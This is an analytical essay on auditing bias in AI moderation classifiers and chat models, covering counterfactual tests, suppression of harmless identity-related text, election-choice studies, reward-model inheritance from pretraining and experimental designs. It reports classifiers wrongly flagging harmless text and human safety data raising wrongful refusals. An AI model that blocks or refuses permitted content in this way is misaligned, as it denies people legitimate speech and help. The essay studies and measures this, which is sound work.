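Hartmann and colleagues also ran a counterfactual test to avoid relying on labels. They swapped the names of marginalised groups for those of dominant ones in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. Most marginalised groups' names raised the hate score, but OpenAI's classifier seemed the least biased of the five. The gaps were generally larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because a score already close to 1 has little room to rise. An audit that uses only severe insults can therefore miss much of the bias.

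### When the filter blocks harmless text

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at texts that a filter should allow. For each group, they calculated

suppression = false-alarm rate for texts about the group / false-alarm rate for all texts

A value of 2 means that the filter wrongly flags harmless texts about the group twice as often as harmless texts in general. These were OpenAI's worst results:

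| Texts | Group | Suppression | Overall false-alarm rate | Implied rate for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments and posts | Non-Christian religions | 2.19 | 20% | about 44% |
| Film and TV plots, and OpenAI's test set | Men | 5.05 | 3% | about 15% |

The filter is more likely to wrongly flag a harmless comment about Islam than a film plot about men, even though the ratio is larger for the film plots.

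Men's high ratio need not contradict Rozado's finding, because the two audits measured different things. Rozado measured how readily the classifier flags insults to men as hate. Proebsting and colleagues counted harmless texts connected with men that it flagged for any reason, including violence. Their film category for men included films about kings, princes and brothers, and such films often involve fighting. In a sample of 50 of OpenAI's false alarms from the second set, 29 concerned violence. The researchers accept that, because of such differences in content, they cannot attribute the unequal flagging to the group alone.

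A regression also separated the groups' effects from one another and from text length. OpenAI's classifier had about 2.0 times the odds of wrongly flagging harmless text tagged as being about women, compared with similar text without that tag. The figure was 1.6 for men, 3.1 for non-Christian religions and 1.25 for Christianity. A filter that reacts strongly to the word "women" may catch more abuse of women, but it can also block more of what women write about their own lives.

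One of the datasets consisted of short templates filled in with different group names. Among its harmless sentences, OpenAI's classifier gave those about disability a median score 1.8 times the overall median but flagged none of them. Those about LGBT people had a median score 2.3 times the overall median and a false-alarm rate 3.6 times the overall rate. An auditor who looked only at scores would have found a problem for both groups, even though the classifier flagged harmless sentences about only one of them.

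### Which gaps the policy can explain

An auditor tracing a gap to its source should start with the policy. OpenAI's current definition of hate protects eight attributes, including gender, religion and disability, but not wealth, education, age or politics. In Rozado's ranking of 78 group labels, insults to "wealthy people" had the lowest average hate score. A labeller following this definition would not mark such insults as hate, so the policy can explain the low score even if neither the labellers nor the classifier made a mistake.

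The rest of the ranking mostly fits the list too. Of the 37 highest-scoring labels, all but "fat people" are on the list, and none of the 18 lowest-scoring labels are. Rozado noted that the classifier gave little protection to elderly, poor or less educated people, which is also consistent with the list. Insults to these groups could not be flagged as harassment either, because the public classifier did not yet offer that category, as Markov and colleagues explained in a footnote.

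The list of protected characteristics can't explain why insults to women scored higher than insults to men, because gender covers both. It also can't explain the gap between Democrats and Republicans, because it includes neither. In all six comparisons between matching political labels in Rozado's ranking, such as "leftists" with "rightists" and "Democrat voters" with "Republican voters", the insult to the left scored higher. The labels overlap in meaning, so these aren't six independent findings, but the pattern doesn't depend on one unusual word.

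This reasoning assumes that OpenAI used a similar list in January 2023. The closest published definition, from the 2022 paper by Markov and colleagues, describes hate as abuse of "specific chosen groups" without naming them. If OpenAI had told its labellers to protect women but not men, the gender gap would follow from its policy. A policy that protected Democrats but not Republicans is much harder to imagine, so the party gap, though the smallest of the three, is the strongest evidence of a bias that OpenAI didn't intend.

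### Causes the audits can't separate

Several steps in training could have produced the gaps that the policy doesn't explain. This table uses the gender gap as its example.

| Possible cause | How it would raise scores for women | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers' judgement | They mark an insult as hateful more readily if it is about women | Ask labellers to judge matched pairs |
| Labelling instructions | Most examples of sexist abuse concern women | Read the instructions |
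| Choice of training texts | "Women" appears in more hateful texts than "men" does | Count the labels, then retrain on balanced data |
| Synthetic examples | The templates name women but not men | Retrain without them |
| Pre-training | The model has read more abuse of women online | Train a different starting model on the same labels |

All these causes would have the same effect on the scores, so an outsider who sees only the scores can't tell them apart. Outsiders could run only the first check without OpenAI's help, and it would show how today's labellers judge rather than how OpenAI's labellers did in 2022.

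OpenAI's synthetic training examples, such as "Latinos are selfish", closely resemble Rozado's sentences. If those labelled hateful named women but not men, the classifier would have learned the gap that Rozado found without any labeller judging a sentence about either.

Even perfectly accurate labels could produce a gap in scores between groups. Suppose that 60% of messages calling women hysterical are hateful in context, compared with 30% of those calling men hysterical. A short sentence such as "Women are hysterical" comes with no context, so the classifier would estimate the probability that it is hateful from similar texts. It would score the sentence about women around 0.6 and the one about men around 0.3. Those scores would match how often such messages are hateful in practice, even though the two sentences make the same claim about different groups.

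A group's place in Rozado's ranking also depends on the term used for it. "Blacks" came second and "African Americans" 19th. "Right-wing people" ranked above both "leftists" and "Democrats", although the right fared worse in every matched comparison. Some of the gap between men and women may likewise come from wording, since "men" can also mean soldiers or people in general.

Labellers' politics could explain the party gap. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) had language models judge hate speech as if they held left-wing or right-wing views. Both larger models became more sensitive to hate against their assigned side. A left-leaning labelling team might do the same, but this experiment involved no human labellers, and OpenAI has not published its labellers' politics.

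### The nearest 2026 replication

Wang and Song ran a stricter version of the counterfactual test on their four models, all from Chinese companies. They filled each of 421 templates with the names of seven protected groups, then compared the error for one group with the average error for the other six in the same template. Two of the models missed more hate against women than against the other groups on average, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points.

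This can be consistent with Rozado's result, though the two seem opposed, because a classifier can protect women more than men but less than other minorities. Wang and Song did not test sentences about men. In Rozado's ranking, women came 21st, well above men at 51st but below disabled, Black, gay and Muslim people.

The models' explanations suggest one reason for the gap. One model labeled "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but labeled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. It gave similar contrasting explanations for 22 of the 30 templates where it had missed hate against women. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, but an auditor can test it. For example, if the model treats the original sentence as a personal quarrel, replacing "women like you" with "women in general" should close the gap.

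### Whether equal insults deserve equal scores

The standard in a counterfactual test is equal scores. Rozado defends this standard by arguing that unequal treatment based on sex, ethnicity or political affiliation is in most cases "deeply contrary to the values of liberal democracies".

Others argue that the same words can harm some groups more than others. Hartmann and colleagues define hate speech as a form of discrimination that denies people equal rights and opportunities. They point out that it can silence marginalised people and lead to violence against them. On this view, an insult to a group that already faces attacks is more dangerous than the same insult to a group that doesn't, which justifies a higher score.

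Some insults also change their meaning when the group changes. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats an old demand that women stay out of public life, while "Men belong in the kitchen" sounds like a joke about that demand. Calling Jews greedy, unlike calling Canadians greedy, invokes a stereotype with a violent history. The speaker can matter too. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) found that people's wish to have a text flagged as hate speech depended on whether they thought its author belonged to the group concerned.

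Unequal harm is a good reason to treat some insults differently, but not to hide the difference in a score. A hate score should estimate the probability that a text meets the policy's definition. The developer can then account for greater harm by setting a lower threshold for groups at risk of violence. The developer would have to state which groups those are, and critics could dispute the choice.

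Differences in how much insults harm each group also explain the results poorly. They might justify scoring insults to women higher than insults to men, but Rozado points out that people don't generally see liberals and Democrats as disadvantaged. Elderly and poor people are more vulnerable than most, yet insults to them scored low. The higher false-alarm rate for harmless text about women shows that greater sensitivity also harms the people it is supposed to protect.

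Equal scores are a reasonable standard when the policy gives both groups the same status and the insult has no particular history of use against either. An auditor can check how much that history matters by comparing scores for each adjective separately. If the gap between men and women appears for "hysterical" but not for "impatient", the classifier may be responding to a sexist stereotype. If it appears for both, the stereotype can't fully explain it.

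### How to run and read an audit

The auditor should choose the pairs and the threshold before seeing any results. Proebsting and colleagues inferred from OpenAI's outputs that its classifier flags text as hate at a score of about 0.40, as did Fasching and Lelkes. A developer who sets a different threshold should test at that one, because a gap at 0.40 may disappear at 0.70.

Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 matched insults and gets these results:

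| | Insult to men flagged | Insult to men not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Insult to women flagged** | 600 | 90 |
| **Insult to women not flagged** | 30 | 280 |

The classifier flags 69% of the insults to women and 63% of the insults to men. Only the 120 pairs in which it flags just one of the two insults are evidence of unequal treatment. If the group made no difference, these pairs would split about 60 to 60, give or take 5 or 6, so a split of 90 to 30 is very unlikely to be chance. That calculation assumes the pairs are independent. When many pairs share an adjective or template, the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole adjectives or templates, as Wang and Song did with templates.

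The auditor should repeat the test with several names for each group, and with neutral and friendly sentences as well as insults. If the classifier flags more insults to women than to men but no harmless sentences about either, it is probably missing abuse of men, and the developer should add examples of such abuse to the training data. If it also flags harmless sentences such as "Women are good colleagues", it is overreacting to the word "women", and more examples of abuse would not correct that.

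Artificial pairs can't show how often the classifier fails in practice, so the auditor also needs real texts labeled according to the developer's policy. For each group, the report should give both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, with the number of texts used to calculate each. If the classifier wrongly flags 3 of 20 harmless texts about a group, the measured false-alarm rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 36%.

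Natural texts can also suggest a bias that isn't there. One model Wang and Song tested wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Most of those errors involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set contained for only some groups. On identical templates, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. When natural texts show a gap and matched pairs don't, the auditor should check whether the texts differ in content before attributing the gap to the group's name.

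Each result applies only to the version and kind of content the auditor tested. Rozado's scores come from a classifier that OpenAI has since replaced, and ChatGPT's own filter is a specially trained version that outsiders can't query directly. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) adds that fairness audits of moderation have covered only text, so they provide no evidence about how filters treat different groups in images or video.

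## Estimating how much bias human feedback adds

When an audit finds that a finished chat model leans one way, human feedback is only one possible cause. The measured lean combines at least eight influences:

measured lean = scope + categories + labellers + example selection + pretraining + later training + system prompt + test

Human feedback can add bias through the definition of what counts as harmful, the categories, the labellers and the selection of examples. Bias can also come from later training, which includes methods based on written rules, and from the system prompt, which is hidden text that a company puts before every conversation. The test can add bias through its wording, its choice of topics and whoever judges the answers.

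A single measurement can't determine eight unknowns. Here are two invented models with the same measured lean, in percentage points:

| Source of lean | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 1 | 9 |
| Pretraining | 5 | −2 |
| Later training and system prompt | −1 | −2 |
| Test | 1 | 1 |
| Measured lean | 6 | 6 |

Human feedback added nine times as much bias to Model B as to Model A, but an auditor would measure the same lean in both. Even a measured lean of zero wouldn't show that the feedback was unbiased, because bias from other sources can offset the bias from feedback.

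### Models before and after preference training

Testing the same model before and after it learns from human preferences can help narrow down the causes of bias. Zalouk and Chen did this in *Measuring and Reducing Bias in LLMs introduced by Reinforcement Learning*, using two small GPT-Neo models and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The human feedback consisted of upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users are mostly white or European men. After training, most measures of bias rose. Completions with female pronouns became more toxic and completions with male pronouns less so, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

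This is evidence that the training changed the models' bias, but it doesn't show that the voters' attitudes to women caused the change. People were voting on technical answers, and the dataset contains no information about who cast each vote. The study also had no control model trained on the same answers with the votes shuffled, which would have shown how much of the change came from the training process. The trend with model size is also uncertain, because the largest model came from a different family and other researchers had trained it.

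Zalouk and Chen also describe an earlier result, in which DeepMind's chat model Sparrow showed more pronounced stereotypes after RLHF. Sparrow's developers suggested that the training had made the model less likely to abstain from answering. Suppose a model declines half of a set of questions before training and a tenth afterwards, and 60% of its answers are stereotyped throughout. The share of questions that get a stereotyped answer rises from 30% to 54%, even though the labellers only preferred answers to non-answers and never preferred a stereotype.

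The most informative comparison for OpenAI's own models comes from Mu and colleagues, who found that adding one set of human safety data to an internal model's training raised wrongful refusals by about 13 percentage points. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the labellers' views, because the selection of examples also affected how often the model refused.

### What a reward model inherits from pretraining

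Even a before-and-after comparison counts some of pretraining's influence as an effect of human feedback. Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained language model, so it may have leanings before it is trained on any labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 leading open reward models for such leanings, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma.

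The researchers gave each reward model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every one-word answer in its vocabulary. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They then compared the ranks of words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with those of words about relationships, such as "love" and "family".

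For the question about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked relationship words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. On average, Gemma-based models had five relationship words and no achievement words among their ten highest-scoring answers, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3. Before any preference training, the pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same split in the probabilities they gave these words.

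The 10 reward models came from different developers, who may have used different labels. To rule this out, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical settings and the same human preference data. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training, then stabilised without closing. With a different dataset, mitigating the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

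More data did not always remove the differences between base models. A third model family, Qwen, still differed from Llama and Gemma after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though that team's training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its leanings too. Christian and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Murthy and colleagues in which differences between base models narrowed during RLHF but did not disappear.

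These results are good evidence that a reward model's preferences don't come only from its labellers. But valuing freedom over love is not a bias about harm, and one-word answers are much simpler than chatbot replies. The experiment also measures the difference between two base models. It can't show how much pretraining contributed to the leanings of either model alone, because no neutral base model exists to compare them with.

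A before-and-after study can overstate the effect of human feedback by including the effect of the reward model's pretraining. In the ideal RLHF formula, training adds β times the reward gap between two answers to the log-odds of preferring the higher-reward answer. Suppose β is 1 and the gap is 0.5, with 0.3 coming from the labels and 0.2 from the reward model's pretraining. A chat model that chose the higher-reward answer 50% of the time before training would choose it 62% of the time afterwards. If only the labels had contributed, it would choose it 57% of the time. A researcher who attributed the whole 12-point rise to human feedback would therefore overstate its effect by about five points.

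### How forced choices exaggerate a lean

Estimates of political slant can depend heavily on the test. In October 2026, one study found that an OpenAI model almost always picked Democrats, while another found that a different OpenAI model mostly wrote balanced text.

The research team Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 US congressional and governors' races. It put the question three times for each race and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), OpenAI's model picked Democrats 97% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals and choices outside the two main parties, as 林 (2026) explains in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report based on the study's public data. The full results look less extreme:

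| Reply | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 (75%) | 86 (6%) |
| Republican | 29 (2%) | 952 (66%) |
| Other | 13 (1%) | 24 (2%) |
| Refused | 313 (22%) | 375 (26%) |

The two models clearly leaned in opposite directions under these conditions, but a forced choice measures how consistent a lean is rather than how large it is. Suppose a model scores each candidate, and the Democrat's lead over the Republican is normally distributed across races with mean m and standard deviation s. If the model always picks the higher-scoring candidate, it picks the Democrat in a share Φ(m/s) of races, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A model with an average lead of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 will pick the Democrat in 98% of races, and so will a model with a standard deviation of 0.4 and an average lead of 0.8, which is 40 times as large.

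The models could also search the web, so some of the slant may have come from the pages they retrieved. IBTimes UK reported that Grok often cited conservative sources, while OpenAI's model relied on Wikipedia and on outlets that have content partnerships with OpenAI. Miyazaki and Thompson point out in *Inside AI's election news diet* (2026) that a model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to get current information about a race from web pages. A biased selection of pages could slant the model's answers without any labeller's involvement.

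Convovo ran another version with search turned off and the candidates' names and parties listed. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. This version changed both search access and the wording of the question, so the results don't show which change made Grok refuse.

### What open-ended tests measure

People ask chatbots to write something more often than they ask whom to vote for. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on writing tasks before Sweden's September election, as part of a project led by Chalmers University of Technology. They combined 107 policy proposals with 77 tasks, such as speeches and opinion pieces, and wrote a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable version of each prompt, for a total of 24,717 prompts per model.

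With the neutral prompts, the OpenAI model wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok wrote mostly one-sided support on 50 of them. No model mostly opposed any proposal, but the wording of the prompts may explain this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt is a request for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support. Supporting a proposal also doesn't in itself show a political lean, because some proposals came from the left and others from the right. The OpenAI model usually took a particular side when told to, complying with 83% of requests to argue in favour and 98% of requests to argue against.

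To check whether the models leaned towards a party, the researchers compared each model's average position with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but no difference between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), reports that the models did not favour any single party.

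The study's distance measure could make a balanced model look close to a party whose views it doesn't share. A party scores +2 or −2 on a proposal if it agrees or disagrees completely, and +1 or −1 if its view is milder. Balanced text scores 0. A model that always wrote balanced text would be 1 point from a party with only mild views and 2 points from a party with only strong ones, whether those views were left-wing or right-wing. This matters most for the OpenAI model, which wrote the most balanced text.

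OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side unfairly, and refusing without a good reason. Bias scores run from 0 to 1. The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored up to 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

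These scores don't show which way a model leans, so one that favoured the left and one that favoured the right could both score 0.1. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones, but this doesn't show a lean to the left across all questions. The test also excluded web search, so it couldn't detect a slant caused by the choice of sources.

OpenAI estimated separately that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. Most people don't ask about politics, so the rate could be much higher among replies to those who do. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of those replies could be biased without the overall rate exceeding 0.01%.

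### From the developer interface to ChatGPT

Convovo and the Swedish team sent prompts to the models through developer interfaces, which programs can use without the chat app. In ChatGPT, the model also receives OpenAI's system prompt and may use information about the person asking. The ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer Convovo's question, and OpenAI told TechCrunch that the test did not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. Answers from a developer interface may also reflect more than the model itself. Convovo added no system prompt, but each request to Grok still contained about 1,240 extra tokens, or pieces of text, that the team couldn't read or remove.

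*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 through the developer interface with ChatGPT on its website, using 100 sensitive questions and statements in October 2025. A language model judged that 18% of the website answers were restricted, compared with 13% of those from the developer interface. Google's Gemini showed a larger gap, 18% against 9%.

The ChatGPT gap is weak evidence on its own. Even if the same 13 prompts led to restricted answers on both routes and the website added five more, chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. The team also gave its standard instruction as a system prompt on one route and in the user's message on the other, which may have affected the answers. Still, an auditor who wants to know what users see should test the product itself.

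*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), reports preliminary results from a study run just before the November 2026 midterms. The study covered 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension submitted each election question four times in each user's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two language models rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

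ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes, so the researchers used the difference between two answers given without memory as a baseline. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than that baseline, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, turning memory on moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

This effect is small, but an ordinary audit would miss it. If memory moves answers to Democrats 0.1 towards the Democratic side and answers to an equal number of Republicans 0.1 towards the Republican side, the average change across all of them is zero. A test with no user history can't detect the effect, and the Chalmers researchers say they left such history out. The Princeton result also doesn't measure ChatGPT's lean with memory off, and that lean could come from any stage of training.

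The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, whereas Convovo's model named a candidate in 78% of replies. The model, interface, questions and instructions all differed, so how much each contributed to the gap is unknown. Still, the gap shows why the 97% figure doesn't describe what ChatGPT normally tells voters.

### Judges with leanings of their own

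Language models judged the answers in OpenAI's test, the Swedish study and the Princeton audit, so the models' own leanings may have affected the results. OpenAI used GPT-5 thinking, which was also one of the models tested. Bruinsma and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had prepared 540 answers for two people to check but had not finished the comparison.

Such checks matter because language models and people can disagree sharply. In Lipphardt and colleagues' study, two of the researchers and two language models judged which of two versions of an answer was more restricted, or chose "both" or "neither". On ChatGPT's answers, GPT-4o matched the human decision 47% of the time and Claude Haiku 14%. Choosing among the four options at random would match it 25% of the time.

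A judge's political lean distorts estimates of a model's overall lean more than estimates of the difference between two sets of answers. Suppose a judge using the Princeton scale rates answers that slightly favour Democrats, at −0.3, as neutral. It will rate every answer 0.3 too high, so a model that leans left by 0.3 will appear balanced. But the error is the same for answers with and without memory, so it disappears when the researcher subtracts one rating from the other. The Princeton estimate of what memory adds is therefore more reliable than any estimate of ChatGPT's overall lean from the same ratings. The judges also didn't know which answers were personalised, though a mention of the user's job could have revealed it.

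People can also judge a model's slant. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models. Because both parties agreed, the raters' own politics are less likely to explain the result, but their agreement doesn't show where the lean came from. The study also found that a prompt could make many models more neutral, so a company could reduce a lean that came from labellers by changing its system prompt. An auditor who tested only the product would then underestimate the labellers' effect.

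### What outsiders can't see

To attribute ChatGPT's leanings to particular causes, outsiders would need information that OpenAI hasn't published.

| Missing information | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Individual labels | Whether errors lean in one direction |
| Labellers' countries, languages and politics | How the labellers differ from the reference population |
| Full labelling instructions | Which errors come from the policy and which from the labellers |
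| Versions of the model saved between training stages | How much each stage changed the lean |
| Production data | How often the lean affects users |

None of these would be enough alone. For example, saved versions of the model would show that a bias appeared during preference training, but not whether it came from the labellers or their instructions.

More is public about the moderation classifier, but not its error rates by demographic group, which an auditor needs most. OpenAI's June 2026 document gives an AUPRC for each of the 13 categories, from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, with 0.790 for hate. The document acknowledges that the classifier may treat demographic groups unequally, but its only figures on fairness are the 2022 AUPRC results for the synthetic examples, which pool all groups. Outside audits have found gaps between groups but can't show which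 stage of training caused them.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A developer could separate several of these causes by training the same base model eight times, once for each combination of two labeller pools, two taxonomies and two scopes. The labellers would be either the company's usual pool or a representative sample of the reference population. The taxonomy would either include or omit exceptions for harmless content, such as quoted slurs. The scope would define harm either narrowly or broadly.

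Everyone would label the same texts, and the developer would keep the base model, later training, system prompt and test the same throughout. The test would consist of harmless prompts that both scopes allow, so that every refusal is a mistake under either policy. Here are invented refusal rates:

| Taxonomy | Labellers | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| With exceptions | Representative | 6% | 9% |
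| With exceptions | Usual | 8% | 11% |
| Without exceptions | Representative | 7% | 10% |
| Without exceptions | Usual | 13% | 16% |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over all settings of the other two. Broadening the scope adds 3 percentage points in every row, so its main effect is 3. Switching from representative to usual labellers adds 2 points when the taxonomy has exceptions and 6 when it doesn't, for a main effect of 4. Removing the exceptions adds 1 point with representative labellers and 5 with usual labellers, for a main effect of 3.

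The labellers and the taxonomy also interact. The labellers' effect is 4 points larger without the exceptions (6 − 2), perhaps because the exceptions stop the usual labellers from relying on their own stricter views.

Because of this interaction, the labellers' share of the bias depends on the order in which an analyst makes the changes. The refusal rate rises by 10 points in total, from 6% to 16%. If the analyst changes the labellers first, then the taxonomy, then the scope, the increases are 2, 5 and 3 points, and the labellers account for 20% of the total. If the analyst changes the taxonomy first, the taxonomy adds 1 point and the labellers add 6, or 60% of the total. Both calculations use the same data and are correct.

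One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over every order. Here it assigns 4 points to the labellers and 3 each to the taxonomy and the scope. The shares add up to 10, but they don't predict what a correction would achieve. Starting from 16%, replacing the usual labellers would remove 6 points and adding the exceptions would remove 5, but doing both would remove only 7. A developer choosing what to fix should look at the individual cells of the table.

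### How many runs and prompts it would take

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs with identical data can produce different models. The developer should repeat each of the eight runs with several seeds, the numbers that determine these choices. If refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, three seeds per combination (24 runs) give a standard error of about 0.4 points for a main effect and 0.8 for the interaction. Testing each model on more prompts wouldn't reduce the variation between seeds.

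The number of prompts determines how precisely the developer can measure each model. To compare two refusal rates near p and have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of d at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

prompts per arm, meaning for each side of the comparison. For a 2-point gap near a rate of 10%, this gives 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² = 3,600. Detecting a 1-point gap would take four times as many, or 14,400.

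The formula assumes that each model gets different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually requires fewer, because only prompts on which they behave differently contribute to the measured gap. If the models disagreed on 6% of prompts, about 1,200 prompts would be enough to detect a 2-point gap. An interaction between labellers and taxonomy is harder to detect because it compares two differences. With separate prompts for each of the four combinations, detecting a 2-point interaction would take about 7,200 prompts per combination.

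Even this experiment would leave some questions open. If one group of 40 people represents each pool, the result may depend on which 40 the developer happened to hire. Repeating the training with different seeds won't reveal that, so the developer would need several groups from each pool. Measuring the effect of pretraining would require a second base model and twice as many runs. To save money, a company would probably use a small model, and the results might not apply to a large one.

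### Estimates that are possible now

Without such an experiment, a researcher can calculate limits for the effect of human feedback only by assuming limits for the effects of everything else. Suppose a model's measured lean is 6 points. If pretraining contributed between −2 and 3 points and all other causes between −1 and 1, then human feedback contributed between 2 and 9 points, assuming the effects add up. If the researcher can't justify limits for pretraining, they can't calculate limits for human feedback either. For ChatGPT, outsiders don't have the information to justify such limits.

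Bias in the labels may be easier to estimate than bias in the chat model. An outside panel could relabel a random sample of a developer's training texts. If the developer's labellers had marked 30% as harmful and a representative panel marked 24%, the labels would be biased by 6 percentage points relative to the population the panel represents. This wouldn't measure the chat model's bias, because reinforcement learning can magnify a small preference or leave it with little effect. For the same reason, the 18.6% of verdicts that changed in Ghafouri and colleagues' simulated panels doesn't estimate a chat model's bias.

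Developers could learn more from labels they already have. OpenAI trained InstructGPT reward models on different subsets of labellers, and could have used them to score matched answers about different groups or parties. A difference between their scores larger than the variation between seeds would show that the choice of labellers mattered. If all the scores leaned the same way, the cause could be a view shared by every labeller or the reward models' shared base model. Repeating the test with a second base model would help distinguish these causes. Training reward models costs much less than retraining a chat model.
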